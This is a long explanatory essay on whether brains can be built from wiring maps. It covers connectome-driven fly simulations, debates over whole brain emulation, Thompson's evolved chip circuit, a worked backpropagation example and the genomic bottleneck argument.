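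The sphinx shows that realistic movement does not imply a realistic brain. If a worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk, a walking fly with a fly's connectome is not evidence that the connectome is responsible. But the sphinx does not show that the fly's wiring is useless for walking, or that Eon's model made no use of it. It also has little bearing on models such as Shiu's in 2024, which had no trained network that could produce the results in place of the wiring.

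eLife published the paper in August 2026 with three reviews, which supported its warning but had reservations about the experiment. Brunton's team wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. One reviewer pointed out that they had not tried one, or shuffled the worm's connections, so the claim was still a guess. Two others noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically. The training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and adapted it to the fly's legs, in which case the model is not pure nonsense. One of them also suspected that the trick might fail for less rhythmic behaviour, such as finding the way by sight.

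The same reviewer asked how anyone who didn't know about the worm could have recognised from the results that the model was meaningless. Another suggested that a biologically meaningful solution might depend on only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx's solution used many. Nobody has shown that this is a reliable sign. A comparison with shuffled wiring is a more direct test, but it fails if the trained part is flexible enough to succeed with any network.

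### A fly's nervous system plays Doom

On 3 September 2026, Google announced that its researchers, with Janelia and others, had mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map, called MaleCNS, has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the muscles. By the following Monday, software engineers had trained MaleCNS to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

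Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one that played Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, said it had trained too heavily on a single track and could not play others. It also made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connections themselves by backpropagation. Mineault called these cool but wrote that the connectome was beside the point.

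Training a connectome's connections removes what distinguishes it from other networks. A program added on top can do the same job as the trained part of the sphinx. To learn what the fly's wiring contributes, researchers have to leave it unchanged and keep the parts around it simple.

### The wiring without the training

Minnick and colleagues did this in October 2026 with BANC, a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept the settings from Shiu's model unchanged and first tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour. Seven met the criteria the team had written down in advance, including the responses to sugar and bitterness and an escape signal set off by an approaching object. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input synapses.

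One exception involved the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off. In a real fly, this neuron drives the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map records only chemical synapses, and those from the take-off neuron make up just 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input, so the simulated signal did not get through until the team added an artificial link.

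The team then put the network in a simulated body and had it search for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with obstacles. It reached 95 per cent of them. When the team changed which neurons were connected, but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the network reached only 18 per cent. This seemed to show that its performance depended on the specific wiring.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system a month later and found a different explanation. The simulated fly did not work out which way to turn from its wiring. A rule that Minnick and colleagues had written compared the odour on the left and right and made the turn. The network supplied a single number, called the valence, that determined whether the fly turned towards the odour or away from it, and how strongly. Rewiring the network reduced this number almost to zero. When Muñoz Arias fixed it at +1, the rewired network did about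 as well as the original, and so did one without the mushroom body, the brain region that had produced the number:

| Network | Sources reached in the original study | Rebuilt version | Rebuilt version with valence fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's own wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

The rebuilt version did not fully match the original's score, but the explanation is convincing because switching off the turning rule left the fly no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had also found that fixing the valence restored the behaviour, and wrote that this did not show that the connectome computes the turn. Their result is still evidence that real wiring can produce a useful approach signal, but not that it can navigate.

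Their attempt to teach the fly to avoid an odour shows how much the parameters matter. The team weakened certain synapses of the mushroom body whenever a simulated punishment signal arrived. All 20 flies approached the odour before training, and none reached it afterwards. But the flies also learned to avoid it when the punishment came without any odour, so they had not learned that the two went together. In the model, two-thirds of the neurons that represent odours were active even when there was nothing to smell, while in a real fly only 5 to 10 per cent respond to a given odour. After the team reduced the output of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, the flies learned only when odour and punishment occurred together.

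### What the wiring does in a body

Muñoz Arias also ran the BANC and MaleCNS maps in simulated bodies, without a trained program to translate the motor neurons' spikes into movement. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs with each map. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons resisted the push. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors, so it evidently depends more on the wiring than on the muscles' exact properties.

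Muñoz Arias tested which features of the wiring mattered for feeding by shuffling them. The response survived when neurons of the same type swapped partners, but almost disappeared when the partners stayed the same and the synapse counts were shuffled among them. A copy of this circuit would therefore need the right cell types connected with about the right strengths, but not every individual connection.

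The simulated flies could not stand and lay limp unless something else held them up. Their front legs often alternated, but the six legs never coordinated well enough to walk. In the air, the wiring could control wing power and turn direction, but a fly in free flight tipped over within about a quarter of a second. To make the flies walk and fly, Muñoz Arias had to add controllers that engineers had designed or trained. Neurons on the maps could then send these controllers commands, such as to turn left or climb.

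Muñoz Arias suggests several reasons for the missing coordination. Synapse counts are only a rough guide to connection strength, the model has no neuromodulation or learning and few gap junctions, and the simulated body may differ mechanically from a fly's. In free flight, for example, the simulated body's rotation halved in about half a wingbeat, while a real fly's takes about two wingbeats. An error in the simulated body could make a controller fail even if its wiring and parameters were perfect.

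Flies extend the proboscis when they step in sugar, but neither simulated fly did, even though the maps include all the relevant neurons and their outputs. Sugar sensors on the mouthparts reach the motor neuron MN9 in two steps, while those on the legs need three or four, and their three-step excitation is 20 to 500 times weaker per cell. When synapse counts set the connection strengths, the signal from the legs dies out before it reaches MN9.

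## Copying a brain without understanding it

When a model built from a wiring map fails, the modeller can measure more of the brain instead of trying to understand it. Whole brain emulation extends this approach to the entire brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that copying a brain requires a database of its low-level details and rules for how each part changes over time, but no theory of how the brain thinks. Suppose the brain combines the colour and shape of an object by synchronising distant groups of neurons. If the synchrony results from the properties of the cells and their connections, an accurate simulation will produce it, even if nobody knows that it matters.

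In their plan, software turns microscope images of a preserved brain into a list of neurons, connections and parameters, and a computer runs the resulting model with a simulated body. If this works, understanding the components and measuring a particular brain are enough to build brain-like computation.

### What a copier has to assume

Sandberg and Bostrom listed their assumptions so that experiments could test them. Apart from the assumption that a copy needs only some parts of the body, the main ones are:

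- A computer can calculate what the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour.
- The copier has to understand the parts and their interactions, but not the whole.
- At some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out all finer detail without losing anything important.
- People can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them.
- A computer that somebody could actually build can run the model.

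The third assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is the most uncertain. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following every atom, but they cannot ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid because those keep affecting the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain is like the fluid at every level. They also mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed, so an emulation probably cannot just average over groups of cells.

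Coarse brain models need little computing but a deep understanding of what each brain region does, while models of individual molecules need only basic physics but vast amounts of data and computing. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the invited experts thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to include the states of protein complexes. This informal poll is evidence of what specialists believed rather than of what a brain requires.

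In a 2023 discussion, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argued that a scan has to capture the brain's synapses and membranes, including the proteins embedded in them, but can leave out most of what is inside the cell. He reasoned that people react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In so short a time, chemicals can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further. The rest of the signalling must therefore be electrical, and in living tissue, voltage differences exist only across membranes.

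This works for quick reactions, but a lot of learning is slow. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes how an animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after eating it, but not if it feels sick within minutes or several days later. A new taste starts two molecular processes in the animal's cortex, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Someone who tested the neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss both.

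The last assumption looks more plausible than it did in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 calculations a second, and a Chinese supercomputer has already run a simplified network with as many neurons as a human brain. If the simulation has to be much more detailed, we could still lack the computing power.

### Why a signal processor might be easy to copy

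In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, the writer Timothy B. Lee denied that there was any reason to think software could ever reproduce a scanned brain. He argued that one computer can imitate another because the designers of the imitated machine specified which details matter. Since nobody has done this for the brain, he argued, a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and small mistakes will grow, as they do in a long-range weather forecast. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2011 post, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, that there is good reason to expect scale separation in brains.

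Hanson answered that evolution shaped brains to process signals. A signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs, but the matter it is made of has far more properties than the signals use. The processor would not work if every knock or stray chemical changed the signals, so a good one isolates the signals from nearly everything else.

Let s be the state of the signals, r the state of everything else and I the input. In general, the next state of the signals depends on all three:

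s(t+1) = F(s(t), r(t), I(t))

The signals are decoupled if changing r makes almost no difference. A simpler rule is then accurate enough:

s(t+1) ≈ f(s(t), I(t))

The copier has to find s and f for each kind of cell but can ignore r. Hanson says weather has no such rule because nothing designed it to process signals.

Decoupling reduces the number of mistakes a modeller can make, but the remaining ones may still grow. Suppose a model adds an error of one unit at every step. The total never exceeds 10 units if each step also shrinks the earlier errors by 10 per cent, but it reaches about 138,000 units after 100 steps if each step enlarges them by 10 per cent. Lee assumed that brains enlarge errors, and some neural circuits do because they are chaotic.

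Hanson pointed out that people still function after a blow to the head, or on moderate doses of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. He wanted emulations that could do most human jobs, and thought the equivalent of a person on mild drugs would be good enough. This is fair evidence that brains tolerate many disturbances, but a general anaesthetic changes only part of the brain's chemistry and the patient stops thinking. A drugged brain also still has all its mechanisms for compensating, some of which a simplified model may leave out.

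Lee replied that finding the brain's key signals would require understanding it in some detail. Hanson said that it would require only a decent model of each type of cell. That is still knowledge of components, so his position is consistent. But Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many peculiar kinds of parts as functional circuits, in which case copying it could require solving as many separate problems as understanding it. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand functional circuits to understand, because about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body. Nobody has counted the kinds of parts and the circuits to check whether the numbers are similar.

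Lee also argued, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, that engineers prefer systems that are easy to reason about, while natural selection does not favor them. He expected brains to have features that no computer could simulate efficiently, and compared them to proteins, whose folding seemed intractable even to people who knew the chemistry well. That comparison became much less convincing in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the folded shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. But AlphaFold learned from known structures instead of simulating how the atoms move, so its success is better evidence for training than for building a copy from its parts.

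### What the artificial ear shows

Hanson's main evidence was that 200,000 people already used artificial ears. In a healthy ear, sound waves travel along a coiled tube called the cochlea, where different places respond to different pitches. Hair cells at each place turn the vibration into nerve signals. Many deaf people have damaged hair cells but a working auditory nerve, which an implant can stimulate directly.

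A typical cochlear implant divides sound into frequency bands and tracks how the loudness of each band rises and falls. It then sends pulses of matching strength to electrodes at different places along the cochlea. It discards the rapid variations within each band, which carry most of the information in music. Many users can follow speech well but hear music poorly.

The implant supports Hanson's claim that a substitute can ignore most of an organ's physics. However, its designers knew that the ear separates pitches and that patients wanted above all to understand speech, and they could ask patients what they heard. They used this information to decide what to keep, rather than scanning an ear and modelling its cells. An engineer who thought the ear was for listening to music would have had to keep different signals.

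The implant also sends its output to a living brain, which can learn to interpret unfamiliar signals. An artificial version of a circuit deep in the brain would be harder to design, because researchers may not know what its output is for. A complete emulation would have no living brain to make up for its errors.

### What the copies still lack

The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues rated 12 prominent brain simulations from 0 to 3 on each of ten features. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every simulation. The builders had generally represented wiring well but had done little to test how their simulations behaved.

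The definition of a whole-brain model is unsettled. In the full text of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues require such a model to include at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons, but in the web edition they require at least 95 per cent. The 2024 fly model that predicted feeding responses had about 127,400 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91 per cent, so it would meet only the 90 per cent requirement.

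Brain maps are getting much cheaper. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the cost to approach $1 by 2030. A map of the human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that a complete emulation project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Mapping a fly's brain at $100 per neuron would cost only $14 million, so most of that money would have to go to something other than mapping.

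Much of the money would presumably pay for recordings. The survey concludes that the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Nobody has recorded every individual neuron in any animal's brain. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish's brain, usually by photographing glowing cells between 1 and 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. In mice, they can record about a million of the 70 million cells at once. Data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain are rarer still.

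OpenWorm shows how missing data can hold up a project. This volunteer effort began in 2011 and aimed to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels to its movements. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the team had to estimate others using data from different species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated worm can crawl but cannot yet do everything a real worm does, such as learn. Its simulated nervous system drives the body but gets no sensory signals back.

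The survey is not neutral about the remedy, because it was written to attract researchers and funders to the field, and one co-author, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems. According to the survey, emulations of small brains could arrive within the decade, but this depends on projects that nobody has yet completed. The diagnosis is still plausible, because the models in question would run on existing computers.

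But according to the survey, nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. More data will help only if they include the right details, and wrong guesses could be expensive. Dalrymple roughly estimated the cost of scanning a human brain. To see enough detail with ordinary light, technicians would swell the tissue to 11 times its size in each direction, expanding 1,400 cubic centimetres of brain to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope can image about 10^-14 cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

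X-ray machines could scan a brain for about $3 billion if engineers made them ten times faster. The scans would show the shapes of cells but would not distinguish many kinds of membrane protein. They would be sufficient if a cell's shape predicts which proteins it has. To find out, researchers would first have to measure both in samples from every area of the brain. If shape does not predict the proteins, the scan could cost 40 times as much.

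### Finding the fault in a failed copy

The first copies of any brain will almost certainly behave wrongly, and their builders will have to find out why. Builders who don't know what a circuit does can't judge which of its defects matter, whereas a mechanic who knows that a pump should move water can tell a serious leak from a scratch in the paint. Byrnes writes that until the simulation happens to work, its builders have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it".

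Finding the cause is hard even for people who know what a circuit should do. When a mother suckles her young, certain cells in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells. Gareth Leng and other researchers needed about twenty years to explain how the cells synchronise. In a model from 2008, they do it partly by releasing oxytocin from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. The researchers knew all along what the model had to produce, and Byrnes expects the same work to be much harder for someone who doesn't.

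Supporters of copying can reply that recordings show what a model has to produce. A recording made during suckling would contain the synchronised bursts, so a copy that lacked them would not match it, even if nobody knew that the bursts made milk flow.

Recordings can also help locate faults in the model. Suppose a researcher has recorded every signal in a small brain before scanning it. She can give each model neuron the same signals its real counterpart received and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, her model of that neuron is wrong, and she can tell this without knowing what the circuit does. After correcting each neuron, she can connect them and see whether their remaining errors grow.

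Researchers found a gap in the worm's wiring map in roughly this way, through the experiments that revealed its drifting neuropeptides. They did not need a theory of what the neurons were for, but they had to know a good deal about the worm's chemistry and intervene in living animals.

Researchers could also test a copied brain by its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning its brain, then checking whether the copy still gives the trained response. The tester has to know what the animal learned, but not how its brain stored it. Similarly, a person's friends could judge a copy of that person without knowing any neuroscience. Behaviour can also show which errors matter, since a small fault that erases a memory is worse than a larger one that doesn't affect what the animal does. But a failed memory test gives little indication of which connection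 in the copy is wrong.

These tests cover only the conditions that researchers recorded or tried. A copy could match every recording of a calm animal but fail to match the same animal when it is hungry or hot. The two neurons that fire at identical moments until their input drops show how easily this can happen. One participant in the 2023 discussion also feared "endless parameter-fiddling", in which a flexible model fits the data well but is still wrong.

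Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids. Researchers could record the activity of a small piece of human brain tissue while it was alive, then slice and scan it and check whether a model reproduced that activity. Organoids are small and transparent enough for this, but they do not normally perform a task, so a close match would not show that the model had kept what matters for behaviour.

Anders Sandberg suggested testing brain-copying software on a network whose function is already known. A program would disguise an artificial network as brain tissue and generate fake scans of it, and researchers would try to recover a working network from the scans. This would be a good test of the software, but the fake tissue would contain only the biology that its designers had thought of.

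For animals as small as a worm or a fly, thorough recordings and behavioural tests could answer much of the debugging objection. Physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording all the neurons in a large brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues want to use small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, and then apply the results to mammals. That will work only if the rules found in flies and fish also hold in mice and people.

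Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a copying project would need some functional understanding to choose the right data and test the results. The debugging objection suggests that it may need a lot. Byrnes expects that people will have to work out how the brain functions before they can copy one, but still agrees that the first step is to map a human connectome.

### A copy is not a design

A successful copy would show that someone can build a working brain without a theory of how it thinks, but not that the arrangement of its parts follows from the parts themselves. A plain list of the targets of the human brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill about 450 terabytes, not counting the synapses' strengths. All of that information would come from the scanned brain rather than from a description of a neuron. The chip that ran games from its netlist was the same kind of copy.

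The copier would also have only the scanned brain. Byrnes imagines the resulting program as a huge database that lists the properties and connections of each numbered neuron. People could run it faster than the original or make thousands of duplicates, but random changes would mostly just break it. They would not know which entries to change to give the brain a better memory, or to make a machine that used only the brain's method of seeing.

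A copy might still help people understand the brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, Asimov Press' companion article to the 2025 survey, describes emulations as tools for discovering the computational solutions that nature has found. Experimenters could stop the copy, rerun it and change any neuron, though having that much control over the game chip was not enough to explain it.

Even an accurate copy of a brain at one moment could be incomplete, because a scan records how strong the synapses were at death but not the rules by which they would have changed. Dalrymple has reportedly warned that a copy without those rules might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories.

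## Letting learning or evolution find the arrangement

Evolution wired the brain without a theory of how brains work or another brain to copy. A builder could likewise try letting an automatic search find the arrangement, by repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that help. Yudkowsky disliked such shortcuts, but even he granted in 2008 that simulated evolution would eventually produce an intelligence. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had already used simulated evolution to arrange real electronic parts.

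### A circuit that nobody designed

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a Xilinx XC6216, a chip whose circuit changes when a computer loads new settings into its memory. The chip is a grid of small cells. Each cell can apply a simple logical function, such as AND, to signals from its neighbours and pass on the result. Thompson used 100 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits determined each cell's function and connections. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

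A circuit with a clock to time the waves could do this easily, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell passes on a signal within 5 nanoseconds, whereas the slower tone repeats once a millisecond, 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the cells could not do it.

A program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make each of the other 49, it picked parents, favoring high scorers, usually combined parts of two, and flipped two or three bits at random.

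None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 the only remaining fault was some rapid glitching during the faster tone, and from about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

There are 2^1,800, or about 10^542, possible strings of 1,800 bits, and the program tested no more than 250,000. It succeeded because it could reach a good circuit through a series of small improvements, just as a builder can put together the XOR circuit in stages. The scoring had to detect those improvements, and earlier attempts failed when Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the level that counts as "on".

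### Why the circuit resisted explanation

Thompson traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells had any path to the output. He then fixed as many cells as he could at constant values without affecting the result, which left 32 that mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

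The chip's designers had meant its cells to be either on or off, but the search scored only the output, so the circuit could use anything else the cells did. Researchers who later probed the circuit found no activity inside it while the input was high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a high pulse, the circuit responded correctly to the pulse's length. The researchers suspected that some stray capacitance charged or discharged slowly during the pulse, but could not confirm it. A digital simulation of the circuit failed at the task, as did a version they built from separate chips with the same logic and similar delays.

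Thompson's circuit is a serious warning to anyone who hopes to copy a brain from its wiring. A netlist was enough to run the 6502 processor's games because the chip's designers had made everything except the on-off signals irrelevant. Thompson's search did not select for this, and a copy of the circuit's logic left out whatever measured the time. The circuit is also a counterexample to Hanson's claim that a good signal processor isolates its signals from nearly everything else.

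Brains are probably less fragile than this circuit, which evolved on one corner of one chip over a temperature range of about 10 degrees Celsius. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits insensitive to those differences would score well. Natural selection has tested brains in many bodies and conditions, which must have made them less dependent on quirks of the material they are made of, but nobody knows how much of that dependence remains.

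### From Rosenblatt's perceptron to deep networks

Artificial neural networks are a much larger example of letting a search find the arrangement. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of threshold units in which some connections could change with training. Each input to a trained unit has a weight, or connection strength, and the unit fires if the weighted total of its inputs reaches its threshold. The learning rule lowers the weights of the active inputs when the unit fires but should not, and raises them when it should fire but does not. If some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections.

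No set of weights lets a single unit compute exclusive or, because weights large enough to make the unit fire for either input alone also make it fire for both. Adding a middle layer of units solves the problem, but Rosenblatt's rule gives no way to train one, because a wrong output may come from any of the earlier connections.

The unit has changed little since then. It still computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to the result. The main difference is that the function now usually responds gradually. With an abrupt threshold, a small change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, so a search has nothing to guide it. Engineers smoothed the function to make the unit easier to train, although this made it less like a spiking neuron.

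To train the middle layers, researchers needed to solve the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation is one solution, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

### One learning step in numbers

Suppose a network has one input, two middle units and one output unit. Each middle unit multiplies the input by a connection strength and passes on the result if it is positive. The output unit multiplies each of these results by another strength and adds them up.

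If the input is 2 and the connection strengths into the middle units are 0.5 and 1, the units' activities are 1 and 2. If the connection strengths from those units to the output are 3 and −0.5, the output is 3 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or 2. The correct answer is 1, so the error is 1. A common measure of how large the error is, called the loss, is half the error squared, here 0.5.

The gradient for a connection is the rate at which the loss rises as that connection's strength increases. For a connection to the output, it is the error times the activity of the middle unit. For a connection from the input, it is the error times the strength of the next connection times the input, so for the first one it is 1 × 3 × 2, or 6. Training then moves each strength a small step against its gradient. With steps of 0.01 times the gradient, the strengths change as follows:

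| Connection | Old strength | Gradient | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first middle unit | 0.5 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Input to second middle unit | 1 | −1 | 1.01 |
| First middle unit to output | 3 | 1 | 2.99 |
| Second middle unit to output | −0.5 | 2 | −0.52 |

The output is now 2.99 × 0.88 − 0.52 × 2.02, or about 1.58, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.17. The first connection changed most because the strong connection after it magnified its effect.

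Backpropagation finds the gradients for all of a network's connections in one forward pass and one backward pass, which makes it far more efficient than Thompson's method of changing bits at random and testing the results. Finding the gradients by nudging one connection at a time and rerunning the network would take a billion runs per step in a network with a billion connections.

### What the trained networks can do

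After credit assignment was largely solved, most of the later progress came from more data, faster processors and better architectures (the overall plans for how units connect). Some of those architectures drew partly on neuroscience. Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, took their layered plan from the visual system, as Etter (2025) notes in *The brain as a blueprint*. Etter thinks most breakthroughs in AI drew somewhat on the brain, but also describes a long history of failed attempts to borrow from it.

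Trained networks now hold conversations, write software and do research mathematics. They run on ordinary digital chips and, according to Quanta Magazine, lack the brain's variety of neurons and the complexity of its networks.

Making the parts more realistic does not necessarily help, either. Most neurons in the brain either excite all their targets or inhibit them all, which is known as Dale's principle, whereas an artificial unit can do both. According to Etter, networks that obey the principle did not learn any better than ordinary ones, though they can learn as efficiently if inhibition keeps the excitatory signals within a suitable range.

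The success of these networks shows that some learning rule can find a capable arrangement, but the brain probably uses a different rule. In the example, the correction to the first connection depended on the strength of the next one, which was 3. Synapses generally carry signals in one direction, and neuroscientists know of no way for the exact strength of a cell's outgoing synapses to be communicated to its inputs. Training may not need this information to be exact. One method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually adjust until these signals become useful. Another uses only the sign of each forward connection, and in some cases has come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet images. Etter writes that the brain's precise rule remains unknown.

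### Understanding the recipe instead of the result

If training finds the arrangement, a builder can succeed without being able to explain it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) proposed that the most useful way to understand such a system is to know how it came about. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog. But people do understand the code, which specifies the architecture, the learning rule and the objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve).

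Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by arguing that some abilities have no short description. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. At the time, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world itself, which is full of facts that no compact theory implies. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns carry them. They cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and suggest that what a person knows about each one may take megabytes to store.

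They suspect that the brain is similar, and that neuroscientists should ask "how it learns to work" before asking how it works. Neuroscientists would then study large-scale anatomy, cell types and the rules by which synapses change, and worry less about which neuron connects to which. A builder who knew these things could vary them to make a different system, whereas a finished set of weights is useful mainly for the task it already performs.

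The proposal changes what counts as understanding, and it will not satisfy everyone. For example, a doctor who wants to know why a patient can no longer recognise faces needs to know something about the finished brain. Lillicrap and Kording also acknowledge that brains may have features, such as a strong division into modules, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

Steven Byrnes makes a related argument in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, drawing on Thompson's circuit. Byrnes suspects that neurons have dozens of minor physical effects besides their main one, and that evolution sometimes used them. A dendrite, for example, acts as a spring when tugged. Explaining every such detail could take centuries. But if a circuit does something useful, Byrnes argues, people can learn what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary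 code that does the same. A programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code, even though researchers still cannot fully explain, after decades of work, how the few dozen neurons in a crab's or lobster's stomach circuit produce theirs.

Byrnes concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than a complete account of a microscopic worm's nervous system. Researchers know which human abilities they want to explain, such as conversation and invention, while any detail of a worm may be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once every five generations. The argument is more convincing for a circuit that produces a rhythm than for one involved in vision, because von Neumann doubted that anyone could say exactly what a visual circuit does. But it may still hold if people only have to describe how the cortex learns to see, and not everything it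 learns. Byrnes thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, and calls the feeling that we already vaguely understand it "not-terribly-justified".

### What a gigabyte can specify

The size of the human genome is separate evidence that the instructions for building a brain are much shorter than a full description of one. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of one of four kinds. That is two bits per pair, or a little under 800 megabytes in all. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* estimates that recording the brain's 10^14 synapses would take at least four bits per synapse for its strength and four for the choice of partner. This comes to about 100,000 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at a factor of a million or more. The exact figure depends on how much information each synapse is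 assumed to hold, but on any reasonable count the genome cannot contain a list of them.

The argument does not work for very small brains. *C. elegans* has about 7,000 synapses. Naming the two neurons at each one takes about 16.5 bits, or roughly 115,000 bits in total. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, so it would have plenty of room for a complete list.

A larger brain has to grow by rules that each apply to many connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador emphasised this "genomic bottleneck" in 2019 and, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), used it to criticise approaches to AI that rely purely on data. Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, which suggests that evolution has encoded useful wiring in those rules. In The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026),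 Ila Fiete of MIT compares the genome to a box of cake mix. The box contains ingredients and a few directions, but the cake's texture and aroma develop only in the oven. Similarly, genes do not specify the wiring between each pair of neurons or the exact border between two visual areas, which emerge from simpler processes.

Kerstjens and Zador, in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, treat this as an engineering problem in which a programmer has a brain's complete wiring diagram and must write a program that a single cell can run to grow into that brain. The program must be no larger than about a gigabyte, finish within about a year, and work for anything from a worm to a human. Listing the synapses would take too much space. Letting each nerve fibre search blindly for its target would take too long, since a fibre that tried one neuron a second would need over 300 years to get through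 10 billion. They argue that these limits push the programmer towards methods like those that embryos use. They hope that researchers can recover the brain's design by asking how a genome would have to specify it.

In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A new theory of brain development*, Stan Kerstjens suggests that a cell's ancestry helps determine its place in the brain. The researchers looked for signs of this in patterns of gene activity in mice and zebrafish.

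Compact rules can produce a lot of wiring. Suppose each neuron carries one of 20 chemical labels, and a table gives the connection strength for every pair of labels. The table's 400 entries set all one million connections between two layers of 1,000 neurons each. Producing useful wiring is harder. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) points out that known growth rules can explain repeated modules like those in the retina, but not how a spider can build a web or a rat can fear the smell of a fox without having learned to.

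In the version published in 2024, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues used a small artificial network as a "genome" that generates the connection strengths of a larger one. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reports that the larger networks recognised images almost as well as leading AI systems before any training of their own, and could also play Space Invaders. This is good evidence that a short description can encode an ability as well as a pattern. But the team found the description by training the small network, not by deducing it from the properties of the units.

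### Short recipes can be hard to find or run

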